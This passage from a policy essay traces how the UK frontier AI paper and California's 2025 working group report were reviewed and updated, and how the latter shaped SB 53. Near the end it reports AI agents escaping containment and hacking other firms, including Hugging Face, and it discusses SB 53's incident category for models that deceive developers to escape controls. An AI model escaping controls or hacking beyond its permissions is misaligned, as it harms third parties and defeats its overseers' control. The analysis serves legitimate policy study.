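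The remaining dispute is about what to do once the information arrives. Incident reports can reveal a common harm within months, but they can't show how likely a catastrophe is if none has ever occurred. A legislature could collect reports for years and still hear that the evidence was insufficient. It can guard against this by deciding beforehand which results would lead to stricter rules and which would let it drop the reporting duty. For example, it might commit to restricting a model if independent tests showed that novices using the model got much further towards making a pathogen than novices using a search engine.

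## Checking the draft, revising it and keeping it current

A team working to a deadline makes mistakes that it has no time to catch, and its findings start to go out of date as soon as it stops reviewing evidence. Specialists or members of the public can catch some of these mistakes if the team asks them to comment on the draft. The team can then publish an account of what it changed, so that readers know which objections it accepted. Somebody also has to be responsible for keeping the findings current after the team disbands.

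### Invited reviewers

Inviting reviewers takes the least time, because a specialist can read a 45-page paper in a day and may notice a misread study at once. The UK government asked eight people to comment: Alexander Babuta, Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano, Sara Hooker, William Isaac, John McDermid, Arvind Narayanan and Irene Solaiman. It thanked them for "insightful comments" and made clear that they had not endorsed the text. The disclaimer was fair to the reviewers, who had no power over the text, but it means that readers can learn little about the paper's quality from their names. The acknowledgement would be the same even if one of them had told officials that a whole chapter was wrong.

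On the day of publication, the Science Media Centre collected comments from more than a dozen other scientists, many of whom responded as much to Sunak's speech as to the paper. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London thought the reports summarised the literature well but wanted a wider range of academic experts involved. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute was relieved to find more about near-term harms than he expected, and called the lack of attention to environmental effects "a huge oversight". Kieran Zucker of the University of Leeds pointed out that most of the risks apply equally to task-specific AI, which the paper left out.

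Two of the scientists commented on the government's use of their own research. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham, who had worked on a report about biological attacks, was pleased with the paper's treatment of the subject but thought models built for biology were then more dangerous than frontier models. Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath said his team's research removed the grounds for fearing an existential threat. The government cited that research but did not draw that conclusion.

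Before publication, a review team can email each important passage to someone who wrote the study it relies on. This can catch misreadings that a general reviewer would miss. Researchers may overrate their own findings, so the team still has to judge whether their corrections are right.

Bommasani and colleagues name 24 people who reviewed the Californian draft, and give affiliations for all but two. Ten were at Berkeley, four at Harvard and one at Stanford, so 15 of the 24 shared an institution with at least one of the report's contributors. The list includes computer scientists, many law professors and Janet Napolitano, a former US Secretary of Homeland Security. None of the listed affiliations is a company or a trade union.

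Neither team published what its reviewers wrote. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, so readers can see whether anyone challenged a claim and how the authors responded. Some reviewers are franker in private, but a team can address that by publishing the comments without names.

### Reviewers who also wrote the sources

Bengio and Narayanan reviewed both drafts. They make a sensible pair, because Bengio takes the possible loss of control of AI seriously and Narayanan has called estimates of the risk from AGI meaningless. But both had also worked on the International AI Safety Report, the Californians' main source on AI's risks. Bengio chaired it, and Narayanan and a third reviewer, Jessica Newman, helped write it.

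Narayanan and Ion Stoica also wrote an article on evidence-based AI policy with all three co-leads, and Gillian Hadfield wrote one on extreme risks with Song and Bengio. In all, at least five of the 24 reviewers had co-written a work in the report's reference list with one of its contributors. Being one of 96 experts on the international assessment is a weak tie, and people in a young field tend to have worked together. Still, a reviewer who helped write a source will notice if the team misquotes it but is much less likely to notice if the source itself is wrong. For the same reason, if the British and Californian reports agree, a legislator should not count them as two fully independent opinions.

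The pool of reviewers was still small in 2026. Hadfield was one of four outside experts behind a new set of state recommendations that November, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Song and Jason Elliott, another reviewer of the 2025 draft, advised on *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Californian report. A commissioner can widen the pool cheaply by inviting somebody who knows how evidence goes wrong in another field, such as a drug regulator, and can ask one reviewer to look only for studies that contradict the draft.

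### Three weeks of public comment

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published its draft on 18 March 2025 and took comments until 8 April. The comment form had five questions, according to the AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. The previous December, the group had also suggested workshops and in-person sessions, but its later account of the feedback describes only written comments and expert review.

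Academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of the more than 60 submissions. That is a reasonable spread for three weeks, but it doesn't show that opinions were balanced within each group. "Industry", for example, could mean companies that build frontier models or companies that only buy access to them, and their interests differ.

The group also received fewer independent views than the number of submissions suggests. Staff at one think tank, the Institute for Law & AI, sent three sets of comments. The App Association, a trade group for small software companies, sent a seven-page letter, *Comments of ACT* (2025), which calls the working group "the agency" and raises concerns about companies that sponsor medical products. The letter probably reuses parts of a submission to a health regulator.

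Bommasani and colleagues summarised the comments without naming the commenters, as they had promised on the form. They report what "some", "several" or "many" comments argued. Readers therefore can't tell whether an objection to disclosure came from a law professor or from a company that would have to make the disclosures, unless the commenter published the comment.

### What changed between March and June

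The final report has a section that lists the main revisions chapter by chapter. The British paper has nothing like it.

| Subject | Comments on the March draft | Revision in the June report |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of risk | The draft did not cover some recent developments | Several new paragraphs of evidence |
| Compute thresholds | Some wanted a stronger defence, others a stronger rejection | Sharper criticism of using compute alone, and more stress on updating |
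| Adverse event reporting | The draft lacked precise definitions and ignored practical costs | More emphasis on a narrow definition at first, and a warning about reporting fatigue |
| Whistleblowers | The subject needed fuller treatment | Discussion of protection for people who are not employees |
| Disclosure | Disclosure should serve a purpose | More emphasis on useful disclosure, and a note on free-speech challenges in court |

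The table can't show that a comment caused a revision, because the group revised the draft partly in response to events and does not link each change to the feedback.

Most of the new evidence came from events. In June, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the evidence connecting AI models to weapons and to loss of control had grown since the March draft. They could now cite OpenAI's April warning about biological threats and Anthropic's May report on Claude Opus 4. Senator Wiener's press release for SB 53, on the California State Senate website, quotes the passage.

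The group advised a narrow definition of adverse events because a broad one would bring in so many reports that officials could not pick out the serious ones. That is sensible for a new system with few staff. But a narrow definition also excludes incidents that hurt nobody but give warning of harm, so the advice works only if somebody widens the definition later.

The draft discussed "safe harbors", meaning protection from legal action. The final report specifies that these are for outside researchers who test models and not for AI companies, a small clarification that may have prevented a serious misunderstanding. One of the three submissions in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) had called it "a risky bet" to limit companies' liability while the size of the danger is unknown. The collection also asked the group to support protecting employees who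 report a danger to the public even if their company has broken no law.

The revision on whistleblowers had less effect than the commenters might have hoped. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, records that legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections.

### Criticisms the group did not accept

Bommasani and colleagues say they "maintain different views" on many of the criticisms, but don't say which ones or, in most cases, why. Readers have to work this out by comparing published submissions with the final text.

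The App Association argued that the draft's emphasis on disclosing training data "may be excessive". It wrote that knowing the data does not guarantee that a model performs well in a particular use, and that developers should test models in the settings where people will rely on them. The final report still lists data acquisition among the areas where the public knows too little. The association's argument is convincing for a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, but less so for frontier models, because their developers cannot list every setting in which customers will use them.

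Arnold and Bernardo (2025) had mixed success with *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They defended compute thresholds as clear, difficult to evade and well correlated with a model's abilities. But they expected any fixed threshold to eventually cover too much, if large models turn out to be harmless, or too little, if better algorithms make smaller models dangerous. They warned that legislators would leave out any way to update the threshold unless the report strongly recommended one, as had happened with SB 1047, whose only adjustment was for inflation.

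They also explained why legislators resist updating laws. Companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will extend its own powers, and the agency may lack the expertise. They suggested that a named body with enough staff and data review the law at fixed intervals. A clause stating the law's purpose could limit that body's powers, for instance by confining the law to the most advanced models.

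The final report gives more weight to updating but doesn't say which body should do it or how often. Arnold and Bernardo had asked for four more criteria for choosing a threshold: how closely it tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is, and how well it lasts. The group kept its original three, which are how early a developer can know the value, how easily anyone can measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. Leaving out risk is less serious than it looks, because the group separately advises legislators to match the threshold to the purpose of the law. Leaving out evasion is harder to defend, because companies have a reason to stay just below a threshold if doing so saves them money.

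The group moved further from Arnold and Bernardo on compute thresholds, writing that these work best as a first filter "if [they] are used at all". The practical difference is small, because Arnold and Bernardo also recommended using compute as a first filter, followed by tests of what a model can do.

A table listing each main point of feedback, with the change made or the reason for making none, would have saved readers from working out for themselves how each was handled. Journals ask for such a table when researchers revise a paper, so most of the Californian team had presumably written one before.

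### How the findings aged

Findings about what AI cannot do went out of date fastest. In October 2023, the UK government wrote that AI agents, programs that take long series of actions towards a goal, "currently struggle to perform most tasks". They got stuck in loops or failed at crucial steps. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues reported that models could not independently carry out projects lasting several days.

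METR, an independent group that tests AI models, measures this ability as a time horizon. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reported that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, when the Californians released their draft.

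METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If we count back from 27 hours at that rate, models passed 16 hours, or two working days, around the end of August 2026. The Californian finding therefore held for roughly 14 months. It is still partly right, because a model that succeeds half the time on a task with a checkable answer may fail at a messier project. But a legislator who relied on it in late 2026 would badly underestimate the technology.

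Nobody can tell in the same way when the British finding stops being true, because "most tasks" has no measure. This is a reason to prefer the Californian wording. With wording such as "as of March 2025, models complete one-hour software tasks about half the time", readers know exactly what to check later.

At the same growth rate, doubling every 3.6 months, a time horizon grows about fivefold in 261 days, the time between Newsom's request and the final report. The California team therefore needed to recheck any findings about AI abilities from its early reading before publication, which is a strong argument for its late additions.

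The British paper's general expectations were more accurate. It said that rapid progress would probably continue for several years, that models might be more capable than tests showed, and that advanced general-purpose agents might arrive "in the not too distant future". It also listed poor reliability on long tasks as a limitation that better software and training might remove. Legislators would have been reasonably well prepared if they had planned around these expectations in 2023, but not if they had relied on the description of agents.

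Some of the Californian judgements about risk changed too. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues listed AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the risks with unclear but growing evidence. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Three of the follow-up's 13 writers had also contributed to the 2025 report, including that report's joint lead writer, Scott Singer. The follow-up was therefore partly a team updating its own work, 17 months later and without a new request from the governor.

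### A new date on an old text

The web edition of the British paper is marked "Updated 28 April 2025", the day officials added the scenarios report as Annex C. That is the only documented change. The text still calls the November 2023 summit "upcoming", describes AutoGPT as the best-known AI agent "as of late 2023", and describes "today's" agents as struggling.

The new date makes the paper less reliable to use, because a reader may mistake an observation from 2023 for one from 2025. Leaving an old paper unchanged is acceptable, and historians will prefer it. Officials only needed to keep the original date on the text and add a line saying they had attached a new annex and revised nothing else.

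### SB 53's annual review

By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess recent evidence and recommend whether to change three of the law's definitions. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, a "frontier developer" is a company that trains one, and a "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million.

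According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must consider federal and international thresholds and take input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It must also aim for definitions that let a developer know early whether the law applies, are simple to use, and can be verified by outsiders. These aims closely match the three criteria Bommasani and colleagues listed earlier.

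The review gives Arnold and Bernardo much of what they wanted, including a named body, a fixed interval and stated criteria. But the department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of this power among the changes legislators made to satisfy opponents. Elected politicians now have to approve every change, which protects companies from an overreaching agency but takes longer.

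The department accepted public input until 1 June 2026. If it reports by 1 January 2027 and the legislature passes a bill that year, the new definition would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, 19 months after the deadline for input. If the number of operations needed halves every year, the rate cited in the British paper, a model that took 10^26 operations at the start of those 19 months would take about a third as many at the end. The legislature would have to allow for this delay when it sets the number.

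The present threshold may also start to cover too many models. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* quotes a forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. All 200 seem unlikely to be at the frontier, where the definition should apply under the law. The revenue test would still limit the heaviest duties to large companies.

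In early December 2026 there was no public sign of the department's first recommendations. The department warned on its online form that it might publish every response with the sender's name, so outsiders may be able to see who asked for what. They could not do this with the 2025 draft.

According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of whistleblower reports starting on 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services starts its yearly summary of safety incidents on the same date. The department will have to do its first review without this useful evidence, but it can use both summaries from the second year on.

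The annual review also leaves out the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines what companies must report. SB 53 counts loss of control over a model as such an incident only if it causes death or injury. In 2026 companies revealed that AI agents had broken through security controls and hacked other firms, in some cases undetected for months. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, gave the Government Operations Agency 59 days to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, including a wider definition of incidents.

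The Governor of California set much tighter terms for this commission than for the one he gave the three scholars in 2024. It had a deadline of 16 November and at least four specific questions, including one about requiring a "kill switch" like the one in the bill he had vetoed. The agency consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. On 18 November the Governor announced the result, which proposes broader incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The announcement does not describe a public draft. In 2025 the public draft and the revisions that followed took 91 days, a month longer than the agency had for the whole job.

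## From the California report to Senate Bill 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047 and 104 days after the Californian working group published its final report. The law, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the largest AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It follows the report fairly closely on disclosure but much less so on independent checks, partly because legislators cut several provisions shortly before the final vote.

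### The report's advice

Bommasani and colleagues condensed their advice into eight principles, which in shortened form are:

1. Balance the benefits of AI against its material risks.
2. Use many kinds of evidence, including history, simulations and adversarial tests.
3. Take care over early design choices, because they shape what is possible later.
4. Use incentives that protect consumers, draw on companies' expertise and reward good safety practices.
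5. Increase transparency, so that the public can check what companies claim.
6. Protect whistleblowers, support third-party evaluation and publish information.
7. Set up adverse event reporting, and use the results to modernise existing regulation.
8. Choose thresholds that suit the purpose of each rule, and make them easy to change.

In the chapters behind these principles, Bommasani and colleagues list five areas in which developers disclose too little: where they get their data, how they manage safety risks, how they protect a model's weights from theft, how they test a model before release, and how people use it afterwards. On testing, they wanted the public to know how much time and access outside testers had, whether the developer paid them, and what they were free to publish. They expected this to cost companies little, since companies already have most of the information.

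Bommasani and colleagues also wanted more third-party testing of models, and they defined "third party" strictly. A developer that tests its own model is a first party, a contractor it pays is a second party, and a third party has no commercial tie to the developer. There are thousands of third parties, with more varied backgrounds than any company's staff, but many developers' terms of service forbid the research they would do. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbor for such research, and Bommasani and colleagues took up the idea.

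Most whistleblower laws protect people who report a breach of the law. An AI company could release a model against its own safety policy without breaking any law, so Bommasani and colleagues suggested protecting people who report such risks in good faith. They left open whether contractors should qualify, since covering them would improve accountability but cost companies more.

The California report proposed requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them too. The state would start with a short list of harms, review the incident reports regularly and lengthen the list if necessary. The California report also warned that such a system needs staff, and that companies under-report even when the law requires reporting.

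### From placeholder to transparency bill

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 as a placeholder for advice from the governor's working group, which did not release even a draft until 70 days later. At introduction, the only substantive sentence in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025) declared an intent to pass safeguards for frontier models, which might include the group's findings.

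For most of the spring, the bill had two parts, both carried over from SB 1047. One protected whistleblowers at AI developers. The other started work on CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups that could not afford their own. The Senate passed this version 37 to 0, and the California Chamber of Commerce took no position on it.

Soon after the final report came out on 17 June, Senator Scott Wiener published an outline of his plans to expand the bill, which he amended on 8 July. His office's press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credited the working group's recommendations for the new provisions. The amended bill would require large developers to publish a safety protocol, issue a report with each new model and tell the Attorney General about critical safety incidents. Wiener told the Assembly's privacy committee on 16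 July that the report contained "very solid policy recommendations" and that "we then incorporated them into SB53", according to the hearing transcript published by CalMatters.

The committee used the report to strengthen the bill further. Bennett (2025), in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*, set out the amendments that Wiener had accepted and quoted the working group in support of several of them. Developers would have to:

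- state the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous, and report when a model reached one;
- disclose whether they could shut a model down, though the bill did not require that they be able to;
- warn the authorities within 24 hours of an incident that threatened lives;
- pay for an independent audit every year from 2030.

The amendments also limited the bill to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue and required the Attorney General to publish a yearly summary of incidents.

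The amendment on danger thresholds is the clearest case of a finding in the report leading to a line in the bill. Bennett quoted two passages that Bommasani and colleagues had taken from developers' documents, one from Google about cyberattacks and one from OpenAI about biological threats. Both passages described the danger in terms of a threshold that the developer's model was approaching. Bennett therefore argued that legislators should ask for the thresholds, so that outsiders could test models against them. The OpenAI passage dated from April, after the working group had released its draft, so the group's extra months of revision affected the bill.

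Those months also left legislators less time. The committee heard the bill eight days after Wiener amended it. Jacqui Irwin, a committee member, complained about having roughly a week to digest the material and thought the 53-page analysis was a record. The Chamber of Commerce was still reviewing the text with its members.

Bennett seems to have made at least one mistake, citing New York's RAISE Act as a precedent for audits. The Chamber's representative, Ronak Daylami, told the committee that the version New York's legislature had passed contained no audit requirement. The committee's next analysis compared the two bills again but left out Bennett's claim.

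### The cuts before the final vote

The committee approved the bill 10–0 in July and saw a much weaker version on 11 September, six days after the last major amendments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists more than a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns". The table shows the most important ones.

| Subject | Before the cuts | Enacted law |
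|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Who can change the definition of a covered developer | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors who work on catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
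| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Developer publishes them | Developer sends the state a confidential summary |

Legislators made these changes in stages. *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the 2 September text, already gives the revenue figure as $500 million and does not mention audits. That text still gave the Attorney General the power to change the definition. Legislators removed that power three days later.

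The committee did not record who had asked for each change, but several match concerns business groups had raised in July. Daylami had told members that her organisation was "heavily concerned" about audits, which she said would create a cottage industry without improving safety. She also wanted narrower definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. Robert Boykin of TechNet, another trade group, objected that the bill would cover every model a company made once one of them passed the compute threshold. The final version covers only the models that pass it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Wiener also needed Newsom's signature, and had told the committee in July that he must make sure the administration was "on board".

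The business groups asked for at least 60 days to correct a breach before facing a fine. The July amendments would have allowed 30 days for the most minor breaches, but the enacted law has no correction period. The law also kept the whistleblower chapter, which the groups considered unnecessary. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further, though the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

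The smaller fine weakens deterrence most for the largest developers. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, but only 0.002% for one that brings in $50 billion. For the larger company, the risk of bad publicity is probably a much stronger reason to comply than the fine.

When Newsom signed the bill, he presented it as a blueprint for other states. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, quotes his signing statement on California's role in shaping "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders".

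### Borrowed wording and competing quotations

The legislature credited the working group in the law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in a database of AI legislation, opens with findings, which explain why the legislature acted. One finding states that the group has recommended "sound principles" for AI policy, and another cites the report by name. Several others repeat the eight principles with slight changes.

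The sixth principle lists third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and public information as ways to increase transparency, but the corresponding finding omits third-party evaluation. In July, another finding referred to "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks; the enacted version reads "there is concern". Bommasani and colleagues had not withdrawn their view that the evidence was growing, so legislators softened the claim without new research to justify it. These changes matter because, although findings impose no duties, a later legislature or a court may consult them to learn the law's purpose.

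Supporters and opponents of the bill both cited the report in support of their positions. The advocacy organisations sponsoring the bill acknowledged that the working group had not endorsed any bill, but wrote that the report "forms the foundation for SB 53". The committee described the bill as an attempt to implement the recommendations, while calling it "very light-touch". Anthropic, which supported the bill, said it put the working group's principle of "trust but verify" into practice. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies asked Wiener to align the bill more closely with the working group's final findings.

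One of the opponents' quotations does not support their point. They objected to sending the state confidential summaries of risks from models used inside a company, and quoted a warning by Bommasani and colleagues that developers should be careful about disclosing specific vulnerabilities. That warning is about public disclosure. On the next page, Bommasani and colleagues write that companies can give the government sensitive commercial information at little risk if the government keeps it secure.

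### The advice and the law compared

The table compares each main recommendation with the enacted text. "Weakened" means the law includes the idea in a narrower or less demanding form, and "added" means the idea came from outside the report.

| Recommendation or provision | Enacted law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose how the company manages safety and security | Large developers publish a framework, follow it and review it yearly | Adopted |
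| Disclose tests done before release, including outside testers' access and independence | Large developers summarise their risk assessments and how far outsiders took part | Weakened |
| Disclose sources of data and how people use models | No duty | Dropped |
| Have independent third parties assess risks | Large developers describe how they use third parties | Weakened |
| Give outside researchers a safe harbor | No protection | Dropped |
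| Protect whistleblowers who report dangers as well as crimes | Covers dangers from catastrophic risk, but only for some employees | Weakened |
| Combine compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Developers must report within 15 days; anyone may report | Adopted |
| Start with a narrow list of incidents and widen it | Narrow list; no agency may widen it | Weakened |
| Use compute only as a first filter | 10^26 FLOP for basic duties, plus $500 million in revenue for full ones | Disputed |
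| Make thresholds easy to change | Department of Technology advises yearly; legislature decides | Weakened |
| CalCompute | A consortium plans it if the state provides funds | Added, from SB 1047 |
| Ban on new local rules about catastrophic risk from frontier developers | Applies to rules adopted from 2025 | Added |

The framework comes closest to what Bommasani and colleagues wanted. A large developer must explain, among other things, how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, how it protects the weights, and how it manages risks from models that only its staff use. It must also follow the framework and can now be fined if it doesn't, whereas breaking a voluntary safety promise risks only its reputation.

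Each company writes its own framework, and the law sets no minimum standard for it. A company could promise only to "consider appropriate safeguards", which would be very easy to do. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, presented this freedom as an answer to companies' claim that they know their products best. That is a fair reason to let them choose their methods, but that freedom makes outside scrutiny more important, and the final version of the bill provides for less scrutiny than the July version did.

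The duty to report on each new model also lost much of its content. The July version of the bill required developers to say how much access outside testers had, whether those testers were independent, and what they were forbidden to disclose. Bommasani and colleagues had asked for almost exactly this. The enacted law requires developers to report only the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. The sponsors had traced one paragraph, 22757.12(c)(3), to a sentence in the report about how developers justify their safety decisions. In July, that paragraph required developers to give their reasons for releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk. In the enacted law, the paragraph with that number instead lets developers comply by putting the required information in a system card.

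Smaller frontier developers have to publish even less. Their report lists the company's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use, much of which would normally be on a product page.

Of the two omissions on disclosure, leaving out data sources did little harm, because Newsom had already signed a separate law on training data, AB 2013, in 2024. The omission of how people use models was a greater loss, because developers disclosed least in that area.

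### Audits and outside researchers

The audits that legislators removed matched the report less closely than the committee suggested. Bennett justified them with a long quotation about the value of third-party risk assessment. But under the July text, an auditor would mainly have checked whether a developer followed its own protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to check. Bommasani and colleagues were writing about large numbers of outsiders looking for dangers in the models themselves. An auditor hired by the developer is also closer to what they call a second party. The audits could still have revealed that a company had published a good framework and ignored it.

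The law could have barred developers from suing or banning researchers who test models in good faith and tell the company what they find. This safe harbor would have come closer to the report's idea and cost the state almost nothing. Neither the July amendments nor the September list of cuts mentions one. Researchers therefore still depend on a developer's permission to check its claims.

Bennett acknowledged that the auditing industry was young, as had commenters on the working group's draft. The 2030 start date was meant to give the industry four years to grow. If the legislature doubted the auditors, it could have kept the audit requirement but set a later date, or let the Department of Technology decide when enough auditors were qualified. Instead it dropped the requirement, which left firms with less reason to start auditing.

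### Whistleblowers and incident reports

The law's rules on what whistleblowers may disclose follow the report. An employee can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

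The law is much narrower on who may use these protections, covering only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes a software engineer who happens to see evidence of a cover-up, and a contractor who tests models for dangerous abilities. The enacted definition leaves out all contractors, although FPF's explainer lists them as protected. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised these late restrictions. Employees outside the group keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, including breaches of SB 53 itself. They lose protection mainly in the cases that worried Bommasani and colleagues, where the conduct is dangerous but legal.

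Legislators adopted both mandatory and voluntary incident reports and moved the job of receiving them from the Attorney General to the Office of Emergency Services. An agency used to emergencies can probably respond faster. The working group's warning about staffing still applies. The Department of Justice had estimated that it would need eight people and about $2 million a year under the earlier version, including for enforcement.

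The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights, and loss of control over the model, but each counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The fourth is a model's use of deception, outside a test, to escape its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

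Legislators could fairly cite the report in support of a short list. Bommasani and colleagues wanted to start with a "tightly defined set of harms". But they also wanted criteria broad enough to catch unforeseen dangers, and suggested authorizing agencies to extend them. The legislature made the list narrower than it had been in July and left the Office of Emergency Services no power to lengthen it.

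### Compute, revenue and two readings of the report

Bommasani and colleagues compared four kinds of threshold. A rule can depend on the developer (its staff or revenue), on the resources used to make the model (such as training compute), on the model's results in tests of dangerous abilities, or on its impact once people use it.

The California report expressed reservations about both of the measures that California later used. A general measure of company size would miss small companies with powerful models, such as DeepSeek, and might catch a large company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. The report also advised against using training compute alone, because algorithms were improving, different types of model need very different amounts of compute, and compute does not show how many people use a model or for what. Developers were also shifting computation from training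 to the moment when a model answers a question, which a count of training operations leaves out.

SB 53 uses both compute and revenue as thresholds. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and if its revenue, including that of its affiliates, is above $500 million, it is a large frontier developer. Later training counts toward the compute threshold. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and another 3 × 10^25 to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the law covers the resulting model.

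Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models:

| Company | Training compute | Revenue | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^26 | $2 billion | All of them |
| B | 2 × 10^26 | $200 million | Basic report, incident reports and most whistleblower rules |
| C | 5 × 10^25, thanks to better algorithms | $2 billion | None |

Company B's duties are also harder to enforce. The section on civil penalties covers only large frontier developers, so the Attorney General cannot use it to fine B for hiding an incident.

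This can be read as following the advice. The legislature combined compute with a revenue test, which Bennett presented as a response to the report's warning about using compute alone. Compute works as a first filter, and revenue then determines which companies have enough money and staff for the full duties. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that a threshold based on staff or revenue may be appropriate if the purpose is to spare startups, and the law states that purpose in its findings. Using both tests also removes one of their objections to thresholds based on company size, because a large bank that experiments with AI stays outside the law unless it trains a model above 10^26 operations.

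On the other reading, the law combines two measures that the working group had warned about and omits those it thought were more closely tied to risk. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued this in September, quoting the report's passage on DeepSeek. They wanted the bill's coverage to depend on how dangerous a model is, not on the size of its developer. Chamber of Progress, a trade group that opposed the bill, also wanted a test based on abilities and uses, although its letter attacked a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold" that the bill did not contain.

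The second reading is stronger on the question of danger. When a law requires a company to meet two conditions, the second can only reduce the number of companies covered. The revenue test therefore helps with the complaint that a compute threshold covers developers who cannot afford the paperwork, but not with the complaint that it misses dangerous models such as company C's. Bommasani and colleagues described a first filter as a way to select companies for closer examination, and a company's revenue does not indicate whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

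But the legislature had no ready alternative. Bommasani and colleagues thought tests of dangerous abilities were promising but acknowledged that nobody had settled which ones were reliable enough to use in law. They also said that developers of open models often don't know how many people use them. Revenue is easy to measure and companies know it in advance, so it meets two of the group's three practical criteria. It is a sensible basis for deciding which companies should do the most paperwork, as long as it isn't treated as a measure of risk.

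The report explains neither revenue figure. Bennett wrote that $100 million had appeared in a transparency proposal by Anthropic, one of the companies the law would cover. The committee listed the increase to $500 million among the changes made for opponents but gave no reason for that number. According to the September analysis, the Department of Technology could recommend tests based on models' abilities in its annual review, so the legislature may return to the question.

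### The law in its first year

SB 53 came into force in January 2026 but did not cover the kind of incident its supporters had most feared. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that OpenAI's agents had broken out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Wiener told Pho that Newsom had been wrong to reject the earlier bill.

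The July 2025 version of SB 53 might have covered the hack, depending on what the agents damaged and how they got out. It covered any loss of control that damaged property, including intangible property such as data. It also covered any case outside testing in which a model deceived its developer to escape controls, whether or not this increased the risk of a catastrophe. An evidence-generating policy should collect warnings like the hack, because it revealed a dangerous ability before anyone died.

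Bommasani and colleagues share a little of the responsibility, since they had recommended starting with a narrow list. But they expected someone to widen it later, and the law gave nobody that job. Companies have no duty to report incidents outside the list, so the Office of Emergency Services may never learn from the reports it receives that the list is too short, and in this case the gap became known through publicity.

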